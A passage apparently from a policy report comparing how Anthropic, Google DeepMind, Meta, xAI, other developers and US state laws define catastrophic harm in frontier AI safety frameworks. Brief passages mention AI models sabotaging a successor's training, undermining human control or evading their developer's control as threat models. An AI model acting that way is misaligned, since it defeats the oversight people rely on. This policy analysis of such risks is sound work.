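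However, unlike the 2023 definition, the 2026 one does not require damage to be direct. Another threshold in version 3.0 covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". An AI model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Nobody would die at that point, and the harm might come years later through a different system. The 2026 definition therefore covers more kinds of harm than the 2023 one, even if it covers a narrower range of sizes.

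In a post explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) didn't mention the definition. It gave three problems with the old policy. Anthropic had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest safety requirements alone. It used biology as an example of the first problem. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and the results of an extensive laboratory trial remained unclear. Including a number of deaths in the definition wouldn't have resolved this, because the uncertainty was about what the models could do.

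A definition would matter more in other parts of the new policy. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable AI, it promises to delay its work until there is a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained". It also publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic says on its website that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which requires knowing what event the risk refers to. Each report must include Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so a more exact definition could appear there.

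Anthropic is willing to be exact about capabilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a detailed test for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In the company's example, effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at the doubled rate. Version 3.4 defines catastrophic risk in the same words as version 3.0. In mid-November 2026, it was still the newest version on Anthropic's list.

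### The comparison with COVID-19

Anthropic does specify the size of a harm in one place. Since 2025 it has had two thresholds for weapons, one for help to people with little training and one for help to experts. In version 3.0 it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from both, renamed the thresholds "non-novel" and "novel", and added a condition about harm to each. It then changed the novel threshold again.

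| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What the model does | Harm the weapon must be able to cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 (versions 2.0 to 2.2) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Not stated |
| Non-novel (3.0 to 3.4) | The same people | The same, for chemical and biological weapons only | "Catastrophic damages" |
| CBRN-4 (2.1 and 2.2) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Not stated |
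| Novel (3.0) | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| Novel (3.4) | A well-resourced team | Replaces scarce experts, from designing the agent to releasing it | Consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19 |

CBRN-4 had no number for the comparison to replace. Anthropic had set that threshold at the point where people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could use a model to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Version 3.0 shifted the emphasis from the team's abilities to the damage.

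The words "far beyond" in version 3.0's novel threshold left a gap. If a well-funded group with several trained virologists used a model to design a new virus about as harmful as the one that causes COVID-19, the non-novel threshold wouldn't apply because the virologists have far more than a basic technical background, and the novel threshold wouldn't apply because the damage would only equal that of COVID-19. A model could have helped with an attack that killed millions without that help putting it over either threshold, though a model that capable would probably have crossed the non-novel threshold through what it could do for less skilled users.

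Anthropic closed the gap in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. In its log, it said only that it had revised the novel threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The log for version 3.4 lists five changes, none of them to this threshold, so the current wording almost certainly dates from May. In a footnote, Anthropic says it has in mind weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Anthropic may have revised the threshold to close the gap, but its one-line reason fits other explanations too.

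The change lowered the severity threshold, so the new virus in the example now counts if the model meets the condition on ability. The change also removed one source of vagueness, since nobody had said whether "far beyond" meant twice the damage or twenty times.

The condition on a model's ability became stricter in some respects. In version 3.0, a model only had to "significantly help" an attacker. Now it has to stand in for expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons. Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The model must enable this team to do all the work, including designing, testing and spreading the agent and preparing it for use. Even with the best AI models of 2023, the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

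If a hostile government already employs such a specialist, a model might cut the time needed to develop an agent far worse than COVID-19 from five years to two. That is significant help, so the model would have crossed the threshold in version 3.0. It doesn't clearly cross the one in version 3.4 if it makes the specialist faster but couldn't replace her. A model that is excellent at designing agents but useless at working out how to spread them would fall short of the version 3.4 threshold for a similar reason. In this respect Anthropic has returned to the idea behind CBRN-4, in which a model gives newly qualified scientists the abilities of a top team, but it has also kept a minimum level of harm.

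It's unclear whether more models cross the threshold now than in February. The condition on ability probably determines the result more often than the amount of damage does. Testers can compare a model's answers to design problems with those of specialists, but they would struggle to predict whether a pathogen that doesn't exist yet would do as much damage as COVID-19 or ten times as much.

Crossing either threshold also has only a modest practical effect. At the non-novel threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on dangerous content, checks on trusted users and measures against theft of the model. At the novel threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and send recommendations to policymakers. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry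 do considerably more, including adopting security that could stop most states from stealing a model, but it can't commit to following that recommendation alone.

COVID-19 is a useful comparison because readers remember it and know that it killed millions of people, the same order of magnitude as the "millions of deaths" in OpenAI's Critical entry for biology. But Anthropic gives no death toll or cost for it, and the toll depends on whether one counts confirmed deaths or all the excess deaths of those years. Anthropic also doesn't say which consequences matter. A new virus might kill far fewer people than COVID-19, say 300,000, but have comparable economic consequences because governments reacted early and closed schools and borders for a year. The threshold also refers to the "potential" to cause such events, so a weapon could qualify based on its worst plausible outcome.

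The comparison with COVID-19 also matters for chemical weapons. The virus did its damage by spreading from person to person, which a nerve agent can't do, so killing as many people with one would take an enormous quantity released in many places. The threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but in practice it is probably about contagious pathogens.

### Comments on version 3.0

Much of the discussion of version 3.0 was about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the day of the release, an Anthropic employee predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". The researchers Williams and Freund, who reviewed the new version for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first rather negative for this reason. They became more positive after a closer look, mainly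 because of the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

Williams and Freund don't discuss the definition of catastrophic risk or the comparison with COVID-19. They note that Anthropic split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones and removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these weapons are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

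A nuclear explosion in a city is catastrophic by any definition, so Anthropic's doubt would have to be about whether AI makes one more likely. OpenAI made a similar argument when it stopped tracking nuclear threats. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would probably kill few people but could make part of a city unusable for years. The cost might have been high enough to meet the 2023 example, but a dirty bomb is far less severe than an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, so Anthropic could have removed it because of its lower severity alone.

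In April 2026, Anthropic published version 3.1 of its policy, partly to clarify two points that readers had found ambiguous. They couldn't tell whether its threshold for automated research referred to faster progress or to more productive researchers, or whether the company could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic did not change its description of catastrophic risk.

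## How do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers define the worst harms?

Since 2024, Google DeepMind's framework has used the phrase "severe harm" without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. Meta also defines the worst harms in words, but it lists the events it wants to prevent. xAI first used its own figures, then replaced them with California's, and in June 2026 published a version with no figures.

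### "Severe harm" at Google DeepMind

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) introduced DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 as a way to identify future AI capabilities "that could cause severe harm". In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) looked for such capabilities in areas including autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described them as the levels at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, Google DeepMind kept nearly the same wording. It was firmer about its method, writing that the levels "are determined" by studying the paths to severe harm, where it had previously written "can be determined".

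Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" in every critical level for misuse. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to result in such harm. The other misuse levels cover cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and they end with the same phrase. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page listed no newer version in July 2026.

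Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" could describe either the harm itself or the added expected harm. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 100 expected deaths. If "severe scale" describes the attack, the model has crossed the threshold, because 100,000 deaths are severe by any sensible definition. If it describes the added expected harm, DeepMind has to decide whether 100 expected deaths are severe. Conversely, a model that led to fifty more poisonings a year, each killing twenty people, would add 1,000 expected deaths a year without contributing to any event that most people would call severe.

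DeepMind measures "additional" harm against a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether it can release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it also considers what other public models can do, and reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. Suppose DeepMind's model adds 5,000 expected deaths compared with a world without generative AI, and a rival's public model already adds 4,900. DeepMind's model reaches the threshold if thousands of deaths count as severe, but releasing it might add only 100 deaths, which DeepMind could find acceptable.

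The main change in version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework is a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels. The level for CBRN weapons covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It seems meant for cases like the fictional company Tarn's nerve agent, which would kill perhaps 200 people in a railway station. Under version 3.0, DeepMind had to call 200 deaths severe or leave the model below its CBRN threshold. It can now call them significant, and it still has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

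The word "severe" now separates two sets of duties, so its meaning matters more. For models that reach a critical level, DeepMind writes a safety case and recommends a minimum standard of security against theft. It also sets alert thresholds to warn that a model is approaching a critical level, and aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. For models at a tracked level, it promises a residual risk assessment and measures in proportion to the risk. The new glossary in version 3.1 describes the two tiers with the words "severe" and "significant" but defines neither word.

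DeepMind has not yet set a tracked level for cyberattacks, so an attack that does significant but not severe damage falls below its only cyber threshold. DeepMind says it may add tracked levels for more risks.

Google DeepMind's two critical levels for machine-learning research don't refer to harm. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. DeepMind regards these abilities as a risk factor that could contribute to severe harm in several ways, so there is no single disaster to measure. DeepMind also has a tracked level for stealth, which applies when it can't rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". Here "significantly" refers to how much control people lose, so the level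 can apply even if no one is hurt.

DeepMind doesn't say why it uses a word instead of a figure. When it published version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it designed the framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity", which assumes some scale of severity. A note in version 3.1 comes closer to an explanation. DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, and that safeguards should be proportionate to a risk's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". That explains why its staff have to use judgement about a particular model, but not why the framework doesn't state the size of harm they are judging. DeepMind's earlier position that society should decide what counts as severe offers a partial reason, but the outside reviewers of its safety case rejected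 that position.

The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap in how DeepMind chose its risk areas. The company attributed the choice to "early research", a phrase still in version 3.1, and described no formal method. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The undefined words are part of that problem, because if DeepMind decided that 200 deaths were merely significant, an outsider who disagreed would have no definition to cite.

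### Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes

Meta first identifies possible disasters, then considers how models could cause them. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta aimed to keep the risk of "catastrophic outcomes" within "tolerable levels". In April 2026 it replaced that framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

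Meta first names an outcome that it must prevent, such as large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams. It then writes threat scenarios, which are paths that could be enough to cause the outcome, and works out which abilities a model would need for each one. In the scenario for this outcome, a scam operation uses AI to pick victims, win their trust over weeks and move the money. The abilities include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and getting payments past anti-money-laundering controls. Meta's testers then look for the steps that hold scammers back today and check whether the model removes them.

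Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as those with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects on humanity that could plausibly result directly from access to frontier AI. An outcome must also meet four criteria, which are close to four of OpenAI's five: it must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI requires a severe outcome rather than a catastrophic one and gives figures for severity, while Meta describes catastrophe only with adjectives. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms will fail its criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves those to its other safety processes.

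The three cyber outcomes are hard to reconcile with this definition. They are cheaper or easier cyberattacks, automated discovery and use of unknown flaws in popular software, and large-scale fraud, each leading to large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss". Meta's example of an attack includes ransoming a company or stealing its most important intellectual property. A ransom that cost one manufacturer $50 million would be a significant loss to the manufacturer, but not devastating for humanity. Meta doesn't say whether its general definition or the wording of the outcome takes priority. Under the general definition, this attack wouldn't count, but under the wording of the outcome, the framework would cover losses thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's threshold.

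This matters in testing because one of Meta's tests depends on how severe the harm could be. A model can reach the High level by exploiting a critical flaw in popular software, and Meta counts a flaw as critical if exploiting it would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Testers at most companies can score a model without knowing how large a harm their employer has in mind, but Meta's test requires someone to decide whether a particular flaw could cause a significant loss.

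Meta changed some of these descriptions in 2026 without listing the changes in its log. In 2025 it described the harm from fraud as "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations". The new wording is probably a little easier to meet, because a significant loss might fall on a few victims rather than many. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2025 version, called the threshold for cyber outcomes "very high".

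For chemical and biological weapons, Meta grades the harm and combines it with the skill of the people whom the model helps:

| Outcome | Weapon | Who gains the ability |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1 | Known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact | People with low or moderate skill |
| CB 2 | High-impact chemical or biological weapons that match known agents | Highly skilled people |
| CB 3 | High-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | Highly skilled people |

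In Meta's table, a medium-impact weapon is enough for a catastrophic outcome if people with little skill can make it, but the weapon has to be high-impact if the model only helps skilled people. This is presumably because there are so many people with little skill. A weapon that kills 200 people is more dangerous when thousands of people can make it than when fifty can. But Meta doesn't define medium or high impact, so readers can't tell whether 200 deaths would be medium or too low to appear in the table.

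Meta's 2026 version also covers somewhat more. CB 2 was limited to biological weapons in 2025, according to the text METR quotes, and now includes chemical ones. One CB 1 scenario used to concern whether small groups could reliably carry out complex laboratory work, and now concerns whether they could "increase the potential impact of otherwise low-impact attacks".

The new framework also covers loss of control, which Meta handles differently. Meta declines to list the harms that could follow if people lost control of an AI system, because it can't reasonably foresee many of them. Instead it treats two safeguard failures as catastrophic outcomes: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. In one scenario, AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. Nobody is harmed at that point,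 but Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once an AI system stops performing as intended. Meta uses this assumption here in place of the severity anchor used elsewhere, and readers who doubt it will find this part of the framework too broad.

Meta also describes outcomes that it is still studying, including nuclear and radiological risk and "large scale death, physical injury, or property damage" from machines that a model operates, such as drone swarms. Meta argues that access to materials is the main obstacle to nuclear weapons, and that an AI model could supply only expertise. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it stopped tracking nuclear threats.

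Meta rates models Moderate or lower, High, or Critical according to how much they could contribute to any scenario on its list, and the severity of the outcome doesn't affect Meta's response. A model that could run large-scale scams and one that could help design a new pathogen can both be rated High, in which case Meta may release them only after safeguards have reduced the risk to Moderate.

The biggest change in Meta's 2026 rewrite was to how much a model must contribute to a scenario. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" the scenario, which Meta's glossary explains as being an essential controlling factor. Now it generally has to "substantially contribute", which means being a material factor. If scammers used a model to write their messages but still laundered the money with older tools, the model would probably be a material factor without being an essential one. More models should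 therefore cross the thresholds, but the consequences of crossing them are less drastic. Meta changed its response for Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A company that lowers its thresholds while softening its response may end up holding back fewer models.

Meta says it starts from outcomes because it expects the disasters it wants to prevent to change less than the abilities of any one model, so a framework organised around those disasters should last longer. This is a good argument for the method, but it applies equally well whether or not the outcomes have figures attached. Meta mentions two difficulties that may have discouraged it from being more exact. It says industry and regulators don't agree on how to define some of the terms in its glossary, one of which is "catastrophic outcomes".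 In a passage on weighing benefits, it also calls putting numbers on either risk or benefit an imperfect science.

Meta does set numerical thresholds for some of its tests. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any one category, with ten attempts at each, must be tested on harder ones. On one test of requests related to biological weapons, Meta wants at least 80% of a model's responses to be refusals or otherwise safe.

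### xAI's hundred deaths

In the first draft of its Risk Management Framework, dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it would focus on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. It applied these figures only to weapons of mass destruction and "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure", and called such events "catastrophic malicious use events". The draft covered only models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI kept both figures in a second draft ten days later (xAI, 2025) and in the finished framework of August 2025 (xAI, 2025).

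Few frameworks have had a lower figure than xAI's, but its importance is easy to overstate. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which areas of capability to track, whereas xAI attached its figures to the requests that users send to its chatbot, Grok. Nobody can tell from a question about growing a virus whether the answer would lead to 90 deaths or 110. In practice, xAI restricted help with particular steps towards a weapon, such as getting round export controls or acquiring pathogens on official lists of dangerous agents. Its filters looked for those topics and didn't estimate casualties.

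The figures weren't a minimum either. xAI promised stronger safeguards for any request with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of "large-scale violence", terrorism or the use of weapons of mass destruction, and said it would "particularly focus" on those that risked more than 100 deaths. A request for instructions for an attack that would kill 30 people could therefore trigger the same safeguards. The figures applied to malicious use, and the framework gave none for loss of control, its other main risk.

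In its first draft, in February, xAI would answer dangerous requests only from trusted users it had vetted, such as safety auditors. In August it loosened this condition and said it might also answer if the information was already easy to find, "including by an internet search". The model could therefore answer a request that carried a risk of more than 100 deaths, because its answer would add little to what a search engine provides.

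By the end of December, xAI (2025) had renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and replaced its own figures with those in California's SB 53.

| Version | Deaths or injuries | Money | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damages | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
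| December 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it | A single incident in which a model gives expert help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Four risk areas, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks |

A chemical attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would have fallen short of xAI's old threshold, but it exceeds California's. A cyberattack that closed a port for a month and caused $3 billion in lost trade but little physical damage could have met xAI's old threshold, which referred to "damages". It would probably not meet California's, whose dollar figure counts only property. xAI also wrote that the risks it covers include California's catastrophic risk but are "not limited to" it,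 so its framework could still cover an event below the legal figures.

xAI gave no reason for its original figures in either February or August. It had published the $1 billion figure seven months before California's governor signed a law with the same sum, so it can't have copied the final statute. The reason for the December change is much clearer. xAI announced near the start of the document that it complied with the California law, and quoted the main part of the law's definition in a footnote.

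In the next version of its framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) credited much of its terminology to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The framework describes four areas of risk as the main routes to "severe or systemic harm", which may affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". This list doesn't establish how much damage is too much. xAI also writes that it checks whether new kinds of risk meet its "significance and severity thresholds", but it doesn't state any.

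Some of xAI's new wording matches DeepMind's almost exactly. Both companies define the risk of harmful manipulation as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that "could reasonably result in large scale harm". xAI cites the EU Code for the term, but the sentence also appears in DeepMind's framework from April. xAI may have borrowed it, or both may have adapted a common source. xAI's definition of severe harm used to be one of the most specific in the industry, but its latest description is about as general as DeepMind's.

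The June document has the same title as the December one and presumably replaces it. It doesn't mention California.

### Microsoft, Amazon and five others

METR collected the wording of seven more frameworks in December 2025. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, whose name OpenAI later used for a different document, rates a model as low, medium, high or critical separately for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. For CBRN weapons, the ratings differ mainly in who gets help. A model is rated medium if it gives some help to an expert with a known threat, high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education, and critical if it greatly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill.

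Severity affects Microsoft's risk ratings at only one point. A model that helps an expert develop a new threat is rated high, but if the new threat is "highly dangerous", the model is rated critical, the highest level. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds to numerical ones because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier AI risk is still developing.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". The thresholds cover CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research, and their definition has no figure for how severe the harm must be. "Public safety" suggests danger to people's lives and health, so it is unclear whether Amazon would include a cyberattack that cost a country $100 billion but injured no one.

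Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, has a biological threshold. A model reaches it if a malicious person without expertise could use the model to make "a viable pandemic agent", or if an expert could use it to make a new biological threat. A pandemic implies harm on a large scale, but Magic states no minimum level of harm for the expert's new threat. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a threshold for help that would let someone with introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. The threshold also covers the design of new weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage", presumably compared with existing ones.

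By METR's count, nine of the twelve published frameworks have capability thresholds, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, covers far smaller harms, including malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which can harm a single person. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as well as large-scale unlawful discrimination. It sorts models into risk categories by their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, not by the size of a possible disaster.

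### Reasons for leaving out a figure

In their explanations, Microsoft, Meta and DeepMind all describe the field as immature, with developing science, unsettled terms and imperfect measurements. Outside writers on risk thresholds, such as Koessler and colleagues, also note that risk is much harder to estimate than capability.

These are good reasons not to publish a probability, such as a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, but weaker reasons for leaving the size of the catastrophe unstated. A company doesn't need a mature science to say that it counts 1,000 deaths as severe, because that is a judgement about what matters. It needs the science to predict whether a model could lead to those deaths. A figure is of little use when nobody can predict the deaths, as with Tarn's power grid, where estimates ranged from 300 to 3,000. But Tarn's specialists estimated that the nerve agent would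 kill about 200 people. The only doubt there is whether 200 deaths count as severe, and a figure would resolve it.

Words have an advantage over numbers for defining harm from loss of control. Meta argues that there are too many possible outcomes to list, and a death toll would be a guess about events that no one has described. That may also be why DeepMind doesn't specify a harm in its thresholds for automated research. The argument doesn't apply to biological weapons, where specialists can at least compare a pathogen with past outbreaks.

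Secrecy may be another reason. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. Withholding the steps to a weapon is sensible, but an attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of deaths a company considers catastrophic.

The law may be the main reason some frameworks define severe harm without figures, at least for xAI, which dropped its figures when it adopted the language of the EU Code. According to METR, the Code requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of risk are optional. A developer that writes its framework mainly for the EU therefore has to specify what a model can do, but doesn't have to estimate how many people it might kill.

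## Where do the legal figures of fifty casualties and one billion dollars come from, and how do developers apply them?

US state lawmakers have defined severe harm with figures, while most developers define it in words. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definition, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier bills had different figures or none. California's legislators settled on fifty between July and September 2025, and the analyses that accompanied the bill don't explain why.

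### The bills that came first

California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, defined "critical harm" without specifying a number of deaths. Harm from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if it resulted in "mass casualties". For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and for serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, the threshold was either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A final clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm, but the harm didn't have to come from one event, so a series of cyberattacks could count together.

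Under this definition, SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and developers could have paid up to 10% of a model's computing costs for a first offence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He didn't object to the $500 million threshold for critical harm or ask what "mass casualties" meant.

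New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come through a CBRN weapon, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. As in California's first bill, the developer had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident.

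The Act was stricter about causation where another person did the damage. If a terrorist used a model to poison a water supply, the harm counted against the developer only if, among other conditions, it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison by a technology-law think tank, calls this a narrower standard of liability than California's. A developer could therefore have argued that a large attack wasn't a critical harm because nobody would have expected it.

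### How California went from 100 to 50

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. They advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the added risk from AI models compared with what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used some of their recommendations to turn SB 53 into a much lighter bill. Companies would have to publish their safety practices, but the state would not decide which models they could release.

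The version of SB 53 that went to a committee hearing on 16 July defined catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to the analysis prepared for the hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The staff called this a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations".

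Both figures and the phrase about money are so close to New York's that the drafters probably borrowed from each other or from a common source, though the committee's staff credited only SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the expert report. xAI's first draft, from February 2025, had also used 100 deaths and $1 billion. The staff did explain the bill's list of dangerous capabilities. They wrote that each would have required expert knowledge before the most advanced models existed, which fits the advice about marginal risk. That is a reason to cover help with a nerve agent, but it doesn't explain the choice of 100 people over 50 or 500.

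By 5 September the bill's count was 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for the hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, including dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempting more companies. The list understandably omits the lower count, since halving it widened the bill, but the rest of the discussion doesn't mention it either, and the sentence about a high threshold has gone. The analysis for the full Assembly, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the thirteen items and adds nothing about the count. It also reprints parts of two letters. In one, Anthropic supported the bill and described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident", without a number. In the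 other, three business groups complained about revenue limits, trade secrets and penalties, but not about the size of the harm.

No reason for the change turned up in the record, then. One guess is that the lower count was a counterweight, because legislators were making the rest of the definition narrower at the same time:

- **One event.** In July the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". In September only the single incident was left. The July wording would plausibly have covered thousands of small ransomware attacks by one gang as a scheme, and the final wording probably doesn't.
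- **Cyberattacks.** In July it was enough for a model to "conduct or assist in" an attack. The final law covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- **Money.** Damage to rights in money or property became damage to, or loss of, property. Property can be intangible, so a destroyed database should count, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

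The second change may matter most. Suppose hackers use a model to write and test the code for an attack on a hospital network, direct it themselves at every stage, and 80 patients die. The July definition clearly covered this case. Under the final one, the developer could argue that the attack falls outside because humans supervised it closely, even though more than 50 people died. Most of the cyber threat models in the companies' own frameworks involve this kind of help to human attackers. The legal definition therefore sets a lower casualty threshold than OpenAI's but covers fewer ways of causing the harm.

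### What the fifty-person line controls

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to harm of the stated size, whether the developer is building, storing, using or releasing it. The incident has to involve a model doing one of three things:

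1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The causal test is easier to meet than the one in New York's first version, because a model can contribute materially to an attack without the attack being a probable result of releasing it. The law also excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere (unless the other source is itself an AI model of this kind) and from lawful activity of the federal government.

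California's law doesn't define "serious injury", which creates the same problem OpenAI has with "grave injury". It doesn't define "incident" either. Nor does it say how likely a 51-casualty attack must be before the risk is "material", so each company has to decide.

The full duties fall on large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

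The figures determine which risks a company has to assess and write about, and the company's own framework determines what happens next. The law doesn't ban a model for posing a catastrophic risk, whereas under SB 1047 a similar definition would have blocked a release. This may explain why the casualty count attracted so little argument, since fifty is a low threshold for banning a product, but requiring an explanation at that level isn't very demanding.

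The threshold for reporting some incidents is much lower. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a single death or bodily injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A developer would therefore have to report a loss of control that injured one person, although its framework would only need to address loss of control that could cause more than 50 casualties.

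Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure of fifty casualties will probably stay until a legislator decides to revisit it.

### New York and Illinois follow California

New York later amended the RAISE Act and dropped its figure of 100. Illinois started from the California and New York laws. Industry lobbyists urged lawmakers to do so because they wanted a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The state Senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial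 Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026).

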